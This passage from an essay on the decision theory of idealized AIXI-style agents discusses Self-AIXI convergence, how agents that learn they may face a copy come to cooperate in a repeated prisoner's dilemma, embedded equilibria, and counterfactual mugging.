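Self-AIXI has the same difficulty. Catt and colleagues proved that it comes to behave like AIXI, but only under the assumptions that its policy is among those it considers and that its errors about untaken actions are limited. Reflective oracles satisfy the first assumption. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the second holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, but Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. With Solomonoff's prior and a suitable universal machine, there is a computable environment in which an agent that plans any fixed number of steps ahead never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs.

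*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repairs the convergence result by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability τ. The agent then eventually tries actions it had wrongly expected to go badly and learns that they work. The paper proves that such an agent becomes nearly optimal in the long run without the doubtful assumptions. This helps in worlds that respond only to the agent's actions, but it doesn't answer the objection in "Embedded Agency" that a predictor may respond to the agent's dispositions. Random trials can't reveal that response.

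### A prisoner's dilemma between similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues, a group mostly at Google that included Hutter, applied the joint distribution to agents that interact with each other. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a "universe", a program that generates the agent's actions and everything the agent perceives. The agent conditions on its action, as joint AIXI does, and plans the best policy from there. The group chose conditioning over intervening partly because it allows new kinds of cooperation and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities.

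They use reflective oracles and also introduce a replacement, the reflective universal inductor. It predicts using a mixture of possible universes, including ones whose inhabitants consult the inductor's own oracle. That oracle answers questions about the mixture's predictions. Unlike with a reflective oracle, programs that stop printing can't distort the predictions. However, all the agents must share one prior, and each can plan only approximately and a limited number of steps ahead.

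Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two agents. In each round, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round, so neither has a reason to protect its reputation. Both run the same program but don't know it. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from a common pool.

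Let β be an agent's current probability that the other player is a copy of it, and p the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent defects. Under their assumptions, the other player cooperates with probability p + β given that the agent cooperates. Defecting is worth 1 + 2p and cooperating is worth 2p + 2β, so the agent cooperates when β exceeds 1/2. An agent that intervened on its action would ignore β and defect in every round, since defecting is worth 1 more for any fixed forecast of the other player's move.

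Suppose α is 0.1, and that in each of the early rounds half the policies in the pool that have defected so far would stop. The agents begin by defecting. If they are copies, a single draw from the pool explains both players' moves. If they are independent, two draws must both happen to defect. Each round of mutual defection therefore doubles the odds that they are copies:

| Round | Probability that the other is a copy | Gain from cooperating | Both agents |
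|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.80 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.64 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.38 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.47 | −0.06 | Defect |
| 5 | 0.64 | +0.28 | Cooperate |

From the fifth round on, the two copies cooperate forever, because every further match strengthens their belief. But the outcome depends on the prior. If 2% of the policies in the pool always defect, the odds can rise at most 50-fold, and two copies that start with α below about 2% defect forever.

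Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) had no way to determine the probability that another player runs the same computation. These versions of AIXI learn that probability from their observations, starting from a prior that someone has to supply.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity provides a favorable link between an agent's policy and its environment. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe and the rest of its world takes 200. A universe containing the agent and a copy of it takes little more than 1,200 bits, since the copy can reuse the agent's description. An agent with separate beliefs about its policy and its environment needs 1,000 bits for the policy and another 1,200 for an environment that contains the copy. The limit on its total prediction error is then 2,200 bits instead of about 1,200. They prove that Solomonoff's prior always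 links policies and environments in this way, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong. The proof shows that some policies and environments are linked this strongly, but it doesn't give the value of α for any particular opponent.

An agent with AIXI's separate beliefs can also learn to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues give it a hypothesis in which the environment reads its action and has the opponent copy it, much like the program that fills Newcomb's box after seeing the choice. With weight α on this hypothesis, the agent cooperates under the same condition as before, but because it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the opponent's. They consider this hypothesis harder to justify by simplicity than a universe with two identical agents. That is debatable, because a program that copies its input is very short, and Wyeth and Hutter use nearly the same program as their example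 of the simplest possible environment. The joint distribution has a clearer advantage when the agent knows that its opponent is a separate machine that moves at the same time, because the opponent then can't copy the agent's action but may still be similar to the agent.

### Equilibria and the return of 0/0

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs, so mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives that allow it. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own conditional beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share a distribution q that specifies what to expect after actions they never take. They prove that in repeated games, agents whose hypotheses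 include themselves get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If all the agents use the same mixture of hypotheses, their behavior also comes close to an embedded equilibrium.

Both definitions depend on beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take, and conditioning on such an action gives 0/0 if its probability is zero. The mixture avoids this at any finite time. Including one universe that produces everything at random is enough, since every finite history then has nonzero probability. Wyeth gives the same kind of answer for an agent that reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of its next decision, but leaves open what happens as the probabilities of the other actions approach zero.

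Probabilities can go to zero in ways that lead to different decisions. Suppose an agent in a single prisoner's dilemma gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. If the remaining ε goes to mutual defection, the agent expects the other player to defect if it does. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating 2, so it cooperates. If the ε instead goes to the case where only the agent defects, defecting is worth 3, so it defects. As ε shrinks to zero, both sets of beliefs turn into certainty that the two will cooperate, which doesn't determine what would happen if the agent defected.

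Meulemans and colleagues answer this question with q, which comes from outside the agents. They suggest that q could reflect a natural fact, such as genetic kinship, or a designer's rule that the players must be copies. Using q makes the assumption explicit, but someone still has to specify what depends on what, as Yudkowsky did when he drew TDT's graphs.

Agents can also hold spurious beliefs that they never correct. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents have to learn their rewards as well as each other's behavior, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent could always take the $5 because it believes that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it would never see evidence against this belief. A bad prior is enough to cause this error, without Löb's theorem.

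Agents with separate beliefs have this weakness too, but an agent that conditions on its own actions can acquire it in another way. It may treat a departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe, like the agent in "Embedded Agency" that associates turning right with cosmic rays. Meulemans and colleagues hope to adapt methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. They acknowledge that an agent exploring this way may disable itself.

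They nevertheless present their theory as a way to get much of what FDT aims for without logical counterfactuals. The agent is unsure which universe it inhabits, and therefore which program it is running. Each action is consistent with some of the possibilities, so the agent doesn't have to suppose that a fixed program returns an output it can't return. Taylor's policy-dependent source code worked in much the same way, and Demski's objection applies here too: the agent could choose an action because of rewards that exist only in some other universe.

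### Counterfactual mugging

None of these agents behaves updatelessly. Meulemans and colleagues set aside FDT and the policy-evidential theory of 2015, partly because they found these theories hard to formalize for agents that act repeatedly. Their formulas still imply that an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. In Dai's version, the request to pay comes on heads and the reward on tails, and an agent that has seen heads refuses because it gives no weight to universes in which the coin landed tails.

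Choosing a whole policy before the toss wouldn't change this. In their theory, the probability of a history h when the agent follows policy π is

$$\rho^{\pi}(h)=\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\;\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}\,a_t)$$

Each percept depends only on what the agent has seen and done earlier in the same history. If the coin lands tails, nobody asks the agent for money, so the history doesn't record whether it would have paid on heads. The formula predicts the same reward on tails whether the agent pays or refuses on heads, so refusing has the higher expected reward. In UDT1.1, the prediction takes the whole policy as an input, so the predicted reward on tails can depend on what the agent would do on heads.

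Even if the agent suspected that it was the predictor's simulation, and that its answer would decide the reward on tails, it wouldn't pay, because it values only the rewards in its own percepts and the simulation receives none. It would sign an enforceable contract to pay if offered one before the toss, since the predictor can respond to its signing. The reasoning that makes it refuse after the toss also makes it keep its money once Parfit's driver has brought it to town, where even TDT pays.

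Wyeth has another reason to be dissatisfied with current versions of UDT. UDT's supporters want a theory of agents with limited computing power, who must be unsure about the results of calculations. Wyeth expects such a theory to require much of computational complexity theory, and says that the best current proposals are claimed to outperform every polynomial-time method but need exponential time themselves. The AIXI variants do not address this problem. They would gain nothing from a calculator or scratchpad, and because they can consult an oracle, they can keep the complete list of possibilities that Demski and Garrabrant said an agent smaller than its world may be unable to make.
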